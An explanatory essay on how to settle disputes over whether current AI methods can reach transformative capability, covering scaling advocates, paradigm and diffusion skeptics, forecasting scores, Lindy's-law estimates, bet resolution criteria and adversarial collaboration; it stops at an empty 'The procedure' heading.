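# How to adjudicate disputes over whether current AI paradigms can reach transformative capability

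## What the dispute is about and who takes which side

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether current methods can lead to it. Some expect that more computation, more data and steady improvements to these methods will probably be enough. Others think current methods lack something essential and that transformative AI requires a new approach. Still others think the main delay will be the years that firms and institutions need to put a new technology to use.

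### What today's systems are made of

Most leading AI systems have a large language model at their core. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers in two main stages.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, and often images, audio and video, and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The task is simple, but doing it well on a mathematics paper or a court judgment requires a good deal of knowledge about mathematics or law, so training produces a broad range of abilities.

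The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. The scorer may be another model that imitates human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can be an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, which is cheap to run and whose results are hard to dispute.

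After training, developers can still improve a model's results by using more computation when it runs. The model can write out its reasoning at length before it answers, or make several attempts and compare them. Its parameters normally stay fixed throughout. It can use anything in its current working text, but it keeps nothing afterward unless an outside program saves it.

Agent software is the outside program that lets the model run commands, search the web, keep notes, call other copies of itself and continue in a loop until a task is finished. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at run time and agent software make up what people in this debate call the current paradigm, though they disagree about where its boundary lies.

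"Scaling" means putting more resources into this recipe. The term originally referred to pretraining, where researchers found that prediction error falls roughly as a power law in the computation used. The formula is L(C) ≈ L∞ + aC^(−b), where L is prediction error, C is computation, L∞ is the error that no amount of computation removes, and a and b are constants fitted to data. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would remove about 11% of the removable error. The curve does not show at what error level a particular skill appears, or what that skill is worth to an employer.

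"Scaling" now also covers reinforcement learning and run-time computation. Someone who says "scaling has hit a wall" may mean only pretraining, while an opponent who says "scaling is working" may mean all three plus a steady supply of small technical improvements.

### What the systems are supposed to reach

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its ability to match or exceed skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Published definitions of AGI vary widely in strictness. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks", a standard that some people would say models met a while ago. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Asterisk essay that two opposed camps wrote together, sets a far stricter standard.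 Its "strong AGI" must learn, adapt, generalize, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and cheaper.

An AI system's general ability does not by itself determine how much it changes the world. A strong AGI would have no transformative effect if it sat unused in a laboratory, and a narrower system might have a large one if it automated most scientific research.

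### The scaling view

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is among the best-known statements of the scaling view. It describes AI becoming superhuman within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, set out their position again in the essay that Asterisk published. They see current developments as signs that strong AGI is coming, mainly because they expect a feedback loop in which AI systems get better at AI research until they can do all of it, which speeds up the research dramatically and closes the remaining gaps.

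The word "all" matters because any work humans still do limits the speed of the whole project. If AI made half of a research project instantaneous, the project would only go twice as fast. So these authors expect progress to quicken before full automation, but not to explode. They treat tests of machine-learning engineering and software work (they name RE-Bench and HCAST) as important evidence of how near full automation is.

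This argument requires only that present methods produce a competent AI researcher, which is less than people often suppose. If a new idea is needed after that, the automated researchers could find it. Showing that today's models lack some ability therefore refutes the argument only if AI research depends on that ability.

The three authors also pushed back their median years for strong AGI (the year by which each gave it even odds) later in 2025, after *AI 2027* appeared. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. They attribute this to events since publication and to improvements in their forecasting model.

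### The paradigm skeptics

Some eminent figures doubt that current AI paradigms can reach transformative capability, and a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found this doubt widespread among researchers. The three most prominent skeptics disagree about what current paradigms lack.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, a system that predicts how the physical world will change in response to an action and can therefore plan a series of actions toward a goal. In July 2026, he explained why he had left Meta to build such systems at his company AMI Labs, and why he considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In October 2026, he conceded that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video effectively, and that AI can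 prove theorems and pass professional exams (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). But he said AI lacks a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect, and pointed to robots that still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training. AMI's alternative, a joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns an abstract description of a scene and predicts how that description will change, instead of predicting every pixel.

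If theorem-proving is within reach of language models and housework is not, then LeCun's objection applies most strongly to the parts of the economy that involve physical work. It is less clear how much the objection applies to AI research, which happens mostly on computers and is the part *AI 2027* focuses on most.

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argues that current AI lacks continual learning from experience. He holds that a mind builds and maintains its intelligence while it runs, by acting and observing the results, whereas today's models stop learning after training. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his announcement that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough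 reworking".

The two founders call their supporting argument the big world hypothesis, and the overview of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes it. According to this hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every agent works with approximations, which become outdated unless the agent keeps correcting them. The known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old material as it learns new material, though Sutton thinks this can be fixed.

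Sutton's second complaint is about where knowledge comes from. According to 金 (2026), in the Chinese report *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he said in a July 2026 speech that language models lack goals and rewards, so they cannot judge their own behavior. He also said that learning from human data has reached its limit because much of the good data is used up. His examples of the better route, learning from experience, were AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, and AlphaProof, which proves olympiad problems.

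This complaint is harder to defend than the first. Developers already train language models with reinforcement learning, which supplies a reward, and AlphaProof itself combines a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning. Sutton can fairly reply that the reward disappears once training ends. But then his case depends on continual learning, and the remaining question is whether adding it would extend the current paradigm or replace it.

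Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure deep learning, wants neurosymbolic world models, which would combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave him an awkward and interesting case in September 2026. It scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 99% with software adapted to the model. The test's organizers found that it wrote compact symbolic descriptions of each puzzle's state and controls. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He denied that it was proof of AGI, suspected that the model would do best where answers can be checked, and said the key question was how robust the new ability is.

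Both sides can claim Astra as support. Marcus said for years that AI needs symbolic world models, and Astra, a leading system, builds them. A defender of scaling can answer that Astra came from a company that pursues scaling, so the current paradigm produced the missing ingredient. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how OpenAI built Astra, and Marcus himself complains that outsiders don't know this. His later criticism puts more stress on money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he grants that there is an argument that reliability is improving, but says it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars going in.

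The skeptics hold different views, so evidence that supports one skeptic's position could have no bearing on another's. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), another Chinese report on Sutton's lectures that July, records his criticism of the industry for treating world models as low-level physics simulators. Sutton wants a model that can answer questions such as whether a person would be happy after taking a certain job.

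### The diffusion skeptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects, but gradually. Their main reason is that the pace of such technologies depends more on barriers to adoption than on what the technology can do. An industry hands over a task once it trusts the machine and has built the workflow and infrastructure around it, which takes years.

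They also deny that benchmark results show much about jobs. In the essay for Asterisk, they accept that AI may soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but argue that a model can resolve isolated software issues at a superhuman rate and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Their long-run view is less skeptical than the title suggests, since they think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work.

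They do not expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to produce superintelligence, because they think better technical design cannot remove the outside bottlenecks. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves such self-improvement.

Doubts about methods and doubts about adoption often appear together in public argument, though neither implies the other. Sutton, for example, thinks deep learning needs a thorough reworking, yet 胡 reports him saying that AGI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years. Counted from July 2026, the first two figures give 2031 and 2036, close to the medians *AI 2027* gave in 2025. A forecast of early AGI therefore does not show whether the forecaster trusts the current paradigm.

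If a language model passed every test anyone could devise, LeCun, Marcus and Sutton would have to reconsider, but Narayanan and Kapoor could keep their forecast of slow economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can develop strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling language models, because they think it would need a feedback loop with the real world. Sutton makes a similar point about experience, but he sees a problem of algorithms that a good idea could solve quickly, while they see a limit on how fast AI can develop.

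### Why informed people disagree

Two studies have asked what lies beneath disagreements of this kind, and their answers pull in different directions.

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. They trace the first camp back through the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the idea of a technological singularity. They find that the camps disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether anyone could recognize it, over what span of time it is reasonable to make predictions about technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. The pace of innovation depends on whether new ideas emerge faster than new bottlenecks. They cite economists' work suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which would favor stagnation unless AI changes the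 pattern. They conclude that the disagreement is mostly about history and technological change, and that its questions may never be fully answerable.

That conclusion seems too strong for the dispute in 2026. People can check whether robots learn housework, or whether models learn on the job without forgetting. One of the study's own cases also suggests the conclusion is too strong. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, holds that growth follows S-curves that level off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72%, but use in the United States has reached about 92%. The miss showed that a philosophical preference can produce a numerical forecast that turns out wrong, though it did not refute S-curves in general.

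For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests said about AI risk in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast. They used several language models to break these statements into conclusions and supporting premises, and sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and identified the premises on which each pair disagreed.

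Factual premises were the most common type in arguments about existential risk, at 38.6%, but they accounted for only 19.0% of the root disagreements. Causal beliefs accounted for 40.1% and forecasts for 25.7%, both well above their share of the premises, while values accounted for 11.1%. On jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of the root disagreements. Values and definitions seemed to play a larger part than their share of the premises would predict only in disputes over AI companionship, where the sample was smaller and the excess was not statistically significant.

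The study is indirect evidence about the paradigm dispute, because it covers disputes about risk among the guests of one podcast, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. The two disputes are still fairly closely linked. One common reason optimists gave for being calm about existential risk was that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists, which is another form of the paradigm question. Koçak and colleagues conclude that evidence can update forecasts and research can narrow causal disagreements, while clashes of value call for negotiation. If the paradigm dispute resembles the debates they studied, evidence can narrow it.

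### Putting the disagreement into numbers

Evidence can help settle the dispute only if people say how strongly they expect particular outcomes. A probability forecast attaches a number to an event that will clearly either happen or not, such as "a 70% chance that this model passes that test by the end of 2027".

A single 70% forecast is hard to fault, since 70% events fail to happen three times in ten. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster says 70% a hundred times, about seventy of the events should occur. Calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful, though. If one event in ten happens, someone who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help us tell which events will happen.

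Scoring rules measure calibration and discernment together. The Brier score is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, with a maximum of zero, and the same forecast scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36.

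| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Forecasters get their best expected score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p − q), so it is lowest when p equals q. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty. Someone who says the current paradigm "cannot" do something therefore risks an unlimited logarithmic penalty.

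Scores evaluate past predictions, while the likelihood ratio measures how strongly new evidence should move a person now. It is the probability of the evidence if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. Suppose, for illustration, that reliable household robots by 2029 have a 60% chance if the scaling view is correct and a 20% chance if the paradigm skeptics are. If the robots arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 in favor of scaling.

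Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is 3 here. A person who began at even odds, 1 to 1, moves to 3 to 1, or 75%. A skeptic who began at 1 to 4, or 20%, moves to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Both updated correctly on the same evidence from the robots, but they still disagree.

High benchmark scores may do little to settle the dispute, because *AI 2027* and its critics both said in 2025 that AI might well beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. If both camps gave that outcome about the same probability, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a record score on one of those benchmarks barely changes the odds between the two camps.

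## Stating the question so that it can be settled

Nobody can settle the question "Can the current paradigm reach transformative capability?" until it is clear what belongs to the paradigm, what counts as transformative capability, and what the deadline is. Without agreement on these points, both sides counted the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 as support for their position.

### Where the paradigm ends

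Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o3 was an early one. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test how well a system adapts to new tasks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

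François Chollet, who created the puzzles, credited the jump to a new idea. He thought o3 was searching through many possible chains of thought for one that solved the task. In his view, giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced these results, and scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 was not enough.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sees the same history as a success for scaling. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. It listed seven things that matter in AI, including raw computation, the quantity and breadth of data, and an objective that keeps working at any scale. Reinforcement learning already counted as one such objective, so Amodei sees reasoning models as a continuation of the same plan.

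Chollet and Amodei agree fairly well about what happened. They draw the paradigm's boundary in different places.

| Boundary of the current paradigm | Where reasoning models fall | Whom their success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining alone | Outside | Paradigm skeptics, because progress took a new idea |
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and run-time computation | Inside | The scaling view |
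| Any deep learning | Inside | Everyone who expects deep learning to suffice, including some critics of language models |

If the current paradigm is defined narrowly, as scaling up pretraining, the skeptics are right about recent progress. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training and not from larger pretraining. But this does little to support a skeptic who expects AGI to be far away, because the companies that were already scaling language models found the missing idea quickly.

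The middle boundary favors the scaling view, but people can draw it after the fact. Someone who meant only pretraining in 2022 and includes reinforcement learning in 2026 has changed the claim. Amodei has a partial defense, since his list dates from 2017, but the list is so broad that it is hard to think of a successful neural network outside it.

Under the broad boundary, LeCun changes sides, because his joint-embedding architecture is a form of deep learning. If it led to AGI, the answer to "can deep learning get there?" would be yes. Marcus would still be a skeptic, because he wants explicit symbols as well. LeCun and Sutton, the other two prominent skeptics, reject adding them. Scientific American quotes LeCun calling neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with neural-network learning, and Sutton saying that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake". A neurosymbolic breakthrough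 would therefore count against both LeCun and Sutton.

Even a numerical forecast can leave unclear which kind of scaling it covers. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as a new age of research. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicts that another hundredfold scaling would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. Scaling pretraining a hundredfold would test this prediction differently from scaling reinforcement learning a hundredfold.

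Hybrid systems are the hardest case. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a language model inside a large conventional program. After its source code leaked, Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), pointed to a 3,167-line component at its center, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He called this classical symbolic AI and concluded that "the paradigm has changed." Most AI companies would call the same component agent software and regard it as part of the current paradigm. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten reported telling Marcus that this disagreement was semantic.

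The commenter was right that no experiment can settle what to call Claude Code. But Marcus also draws a practical conclusion that people can test, which is that adding symbolic parts does more than scaling alone. They could run an old model in the new software and a new model in the old software, and see which change makes the bigger difference.

### What counts as getting there

The term "transformative capability" is as ambiguous as "current AI paradigms". People usually define it by a benchmark, a job description or an economic effect, and the same system can meet one definition but not another.

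Benchmarks settle the question most clearly. ARC Prize set 85% as the score for its grand prize, and o3's more expensive run exceeded that score, though it did not meet the prize's conditions on efficiency and open-source code. If "getting there" had meant scoring 85% on ARC-AGI-1, the paradigm, drawn at the middle boundary, would have got there in December 2024. But the run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a human solver, and Chollet denied that o3 was AGI.

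A job description is closer to what people care about, but it can hide several claims of very different strength. Amodei had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of lines of code. He told Patel that this came true at Anthropic and some other firms, but that people had taken him to mean that 90% of software engineers would be unnecessary. He then set out the steps in between:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
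2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the tasks that engineers have today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

A forecast that "AI will do programmers' work" could come true at any of these points, and they may be years apart. Patel added that in one sense compilers, which turn a programmer's code into machine instructions, already write all the lines.

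Questions about what AI is able to do are also hard to settle. One forecast posted at Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as AI "intelligent enough" to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. To resolve that forecast, a judge would have to decide whether AI could do jobs it had not yet done. If the forecast instead required AI to be doing those jobs, the judge could observe the result, but it would also depend on whether employers chose to use AI.

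An economic effect fits the definition of transformative AI best, but it mixes capability with adoption even more thoroughly. If economic growth stays ordinary through 2035, a paradigm skeptic would say the systems weren't good enough, and a diffusion skeptic would say firms were slow to use them. Amodei thinks capability and adoption are both growing fast, with adoption trailing. Patel suspects that people blame slow adoption when the models can't do the work, since firms hire humans all the time and a human takes longer to brief than an AI. Growth figures alone can't separate these explanations, so an economic criterion needs a capability criterion alongside it.

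### Separating whether from when

Even a precise goal leaves two questions tangled together: whether the current paradigm is sufficient, and how soon AI of any kind will reach the goal. A simple formula separates them:

P(by date T) = s + (1 − s) × n

Here s is the chance that the current paradigm reaches the goal by T, and n is the chance, if it doesn't, that someone finds a successor and scales it up in time.

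Two imaginary forecasters can disagree strongly about the paradigm and still have no reason to bet against each other on the date. The first trusts the current paradigm and sets s at 40%, but thinks a replacement would take a long time and sets n at 10%. The total is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 46%. The second thinks language models are a dead end and sets s at 5%, but expects a replacement fairly soon and sets n at 43%. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.43, which is also about 46%.

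Under the formula, the forecast of someone who doubts the current paradigm should depend more on how quickly researchers find and develop new ideas than on the next language model. If s is 10% and n is 36%, raising s by ten percentage points adds 6.4 points to the total, while raising n by ten points adds 9.

### Alexander's argument that a successor could come soon

Many skeptics go straight from "language models can't do it" to "AGI is a long way off". Scott Alexander disputed that inference in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He and Gary Marcus had previously debated whether AI needs a new paradigm, and Marcus had answered "Probably so" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* Alexander's post accepts, for the sake of argument, that it does and asks how large the shift would have to be.

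He lists the main advances that led to today's systems: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. He expects AGI to share the older advances, because the brain is also a kind of neural network. He thinks critics like LeCun and Marcus usually believe the field went wrong with the transformer. The question is then how long it will take to find another idea as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

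Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a companion essay from the same month, explains the law with a geyser. If a sign shows that the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, it is quite likely to erupt again within the hour. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour is very unlikely, because you would have to have arrived in the last hour of a 100,000-year gap.

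The mathematics is short. Suppose you arrive at a random moment in the gap between two events, so that the fraction of the gap already behind you is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t years have passed, the next event comes within s′ more years only if that fraction is at least t / (t + s′). The chance of this is:

P(next event within s′ years) = s′ / (t + s′)

The transformer is nine years old, so the law gives a 3/12 = 25% chance of a comparable idea within three years and a 5/14 ≈ 36% chance within five. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so the chance of a comparable idea reaches 25% in a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another shift of this size should allow a 25% chance that the shift comes within three to five years, about as soon as many believers in language models expect AGI.

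Putting the 36% into the earlier formula, with s at 10%, gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.36 ≈ 42% within five years. If n is half as large, the total is 26%. Both figures are too high for a skeptic to dismiss, but they depend on three assumptions.

**How big the missing idea is.** This choice affects the answer enormously, as the table shows for a five-year period with s at 10%.

| Last idea as big as the missing one | Years ago | Chance of another within five years | Total chance |
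|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 2 | 71% | 74% |
| Transformer | 9 | 36% | 42% |
| Deep learning | 16 | 24% | 31% |
| Backpropagation becomes practical | 40 | 11% | 20% |
| Digital computing | about 80 | 6% | 15% |

The commenters at Astral Codex Ten defended several of these rows. One called the transformer a clever improvement on earlier networks, not a new paradigm, which would push the comparison back to deep learning. Another thought language models can't learn on the job because of how developers train all such networks, and that a fix might mean going back to before 1986, around when backpropagation (the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters) became widely known. A third suspected that the brain is efficient because it uses analog computation, and proposed the 80-year figure.

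Readers also doubted that Lindy's law applies. In 2007, forty years after multi-layer networks, it would have predicted about forty more years of waiting, but deep learning arrived in three. In 2011, a year after deep learning arrived, it would have predicted another revolution within a year. Alexander replied that recent gaps deserve more weight because the pace may have changed. That is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of AI research, and his companion essay recommends the law only for cases of true ignorance. If we instead assume a steady rate, two ideas as big as deep learning or the transformer in the 59 years since 1967 imply about a 16% chance of another within five years, which brings the total to 24%.

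The low figure may be too pessimistic, since far more people work on AI now than in 1967. Alexander adds that AI systems will increasingly help with the research. He expects these two effects to outweigh the slowdown as easy discoveries run out, so he regards the law's waiting times as an upper bound.

**Whether one idea is enough.** One commenter remarked that a skeptic can postulate that AGI is 20 to 100 paradigms away, in which case n is close to zero and the total falls to about s. Marcus considers neurosymbolic AI only the first of four steps he laid out in 2020, and says the other three are still to come. If each of those three had an independent 36% chance of arriving within five years, the chance of all three arriving would be about 5%, and the total would be 14%. Assuming independence is probably too harsh, because the same rush of money and researchers could produce several advances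 together.

Lindy's law is used to estimate when an idea will arrive, but n also depends on someone scaling that idea into a working system. If that takes two years, the idea has to arrive within three years, so n falls from 36% to 25% and the total from 42% to about 33%. If it takes five years, as it did to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, nothing discovered from now on would be ready in time.

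Alexander thinks the next delay will be much shorter, because most of those five years went into building up computing power that laboratories now have. One commenter objected that OpenAI was also running experiments, many of which depended on the results of earlier ones, and guessed that ChatGPT would have taken at least a couple of years even with today's hardware. Others disagreed about funding for rival approaches. One thought that language models get nearly all the money, so a rival would first have to reach the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, in universities. Another answered that Sutskever, LeCun, Mira Murati and David Silver had each raised more than a billion dollars for start-ups outside the mainstream, but admitted that Murati's was a weak example.

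Alexander's least supported claim is that a new paradigm would probably start at the level where language models stop. He imagines companies spending a few confused months trying out proposals they already have, after which scaling continues. Reasoning models fit that picture, since OpenAI built them on top of GPT-4o. But a design that replaces language models, as LeCun's is meant to do, may start far behind them and have to catch up. Alexander's forecast is therefore much stronger for additions to the current paradigm than for replacements.

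Another danger is that s and n are linked. One reader expected that if scaling stalled, the world economy would crash and investment in AI would drop by orders of magnitude. That would reduce n in exactly the cases where a successor is needed.

One commenter who doubts that language models will scale to superintelligence estimated that superintelligence is roughly 5 to 25 years away, but allowed that it could come earlier or later than that. Lindy's law, counting from the transformer, puts 36% of the probability before that range, 38% inside it and 26% after it. So the commenter seems to expect a somewhat longer wait than Alexander does, but their views are much closer to each other than either is to the view that AGI is too distant to worry about. Alexander's numbers are fragile, but his main point still holds that a low s does not justify a distant date unless there is also a reason for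 a low n.

### Writing resolution criteria

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, a response to Alexander's companion essay, Runchey asks why more people don't demand models that specify in advance when they would count as wrong. For a forecast or a bet, the resolution criterion sets that condition, and a single vague word can ruin it. Mondaq's *It's Not on the House* describes prediction-market contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in Bad Bunny's halftime show. She appeared briefly in the background without a microphone. Because the contracts did not clearly define "perform", the platforms had to decide what to do with millions of dollars in bets.

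A wager between the AI researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle shows the same difficulty in this field. They bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027, but the term "Transformer-like" is imprecise. Some traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that copies the wager, asked how it would count hybrids such as Jamba, which combines transformer layers with layers of another kind. In April 2026, traders gave the transformer side a 64% chance of winning. One trader stopped betting against transformers after deciding that researchers would work on reinforcement learning instead of new architectures. The transformer side could thus win even if all the progress came from a new training method.

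A pair of opponents can avoid most of these problems by settling the following points before either gives a probability.

1. Fix the boundary by listing what is inside it. The list should cover the network's design, how developers train it, and whether its parameters may change after release. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* offers a good model for the first item. It counts a network as a transformer if attention layers do most of the work of combining information from different parts of the input.

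2. Fix the goal and the date. The goal should be something a judge can observe, with a pass mark and a maximum cost. The parties should also say whether an unreleased system counts, and whether the deadline applies to the result or to its publication.

3. Name the judge, and a substitute. The judge needs a rule for close calls. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, the market's creator was the judge and promised to resolve a result too close to call as "Yes", since no rival would have clearly surpassed transformers. Some forecasting projects rely on a later vote by a panel.

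4. List the permitted tools and human help. GPT-6 Astra's jump in puzzle score with adapted software shows how much this can matter. The criterion should state who may write such software, whether they may see the tasks first, and whether a person may step in when the system gets stuck.

5. Decide what happens to hybrids. A majority rule like the one for attention layers helps, but it can still leave room for argument. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten recalled that one of Alibaba's Qwen models is about three-quarters state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. Some layers of this type are mathematically close to linear attention, which the market counts as attention. Another option is a removal test, in which the judge asks whether the system would still pass without the disputed part.

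6. Decide what happens if nobody outside the company knows how the system works. The parties could void the bet, or let the judge rule on public evidence. Without such a rule, a developer's secrecy could leave the sufficiency question open after the goal has been reached.

It also helps to ask two questions instead of one. The first could be whether, by the end of 2031, any AI system will complete 90% of a sealed set of 200 office projects without human help, to a standard that paying clients accept and for less than a professional would charge. The second could be whether the first system to do so falls inside the agreed boundary. P is the probability that the answer to the first question is yes. Multiplying P by the probability of a yes to the second, given a yes to the first, gives a figure slightly below s, because a successor paradigm could succeed first even if the current one would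 also have met the deadline.

Before signing, each side should separately apply the draft to existing systems, such as o3, Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra, and list which ones fall inside the boundary. If their lists differ, the wording needs more work.

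## Running an adversarial collaboration

Opponents who agree on the wording of a question can still argue for years about what the evidence shows. In an adversarial collaboration, they design a test together, write down in advance what each possible result would mean, and publish the outcome jointly. Psychologists developed the method for disputes that an experiment could test. Forecasters have since applied it to AI, where the decisive events may be decades away, so opponents have to compare forecasts as well as data.

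### Where the method comes from

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) sets out the method in a dispute about Linda, a fictional woman who is bright and outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. In earlier experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people judged Linda more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error a conjunction effect. Kahneman thought people made it because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than an ordinary one.

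Ralph Hertwig argued that the error disappears when people estimate how many women in a group of women like Linda fit a description. He blamed the apparent exceptions on the ambiguous word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes friends who aren't colleagues. Hertwig therefore proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is harder to misread. Kahneman accepted this wording but predicted that the error would persist. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data.

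Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda belonged to each category. A result counted as a conjunction effect if the average estimate was significantly higher for the combined category than for bank tellers alone.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one extra category | Experiment 2: no extra category | Experiment 3: five extra categories |
|---|---|---|---|
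| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| The same, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, students also estimated the number of high school teachers, and the error appeared with both wordings, as Kahneman had predicted. But a parallel story about a man named James produced no error with any wording. Hertwig suspected that the extra categories were distorting the answers and proposed a second experiment without them. This time the error disappeared with his wording. Kahneman then proposed a third experiment, in which students first ranked the target and five extra categories, and the error came back.

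Kahneman wrote that the second experiment had completely surprised him. He suggested that people think more analytically about a category when they judge it alone, admitted that he had thought of this after seeing the data, and listed experiments that could test it. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" seemed to matter less when extra categories were present, but thought it too early to say it didn't matter there at all. They still disagreed at the end, but they had learned that an apparently irrelevant category can make the error appear or disappear, which neither had predicted.

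The article presented the method as new. The journal's *Erratum* (2001) reported that Edwin Locke had since pointed out a similar project he had carried out earlier with two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

### The procedure

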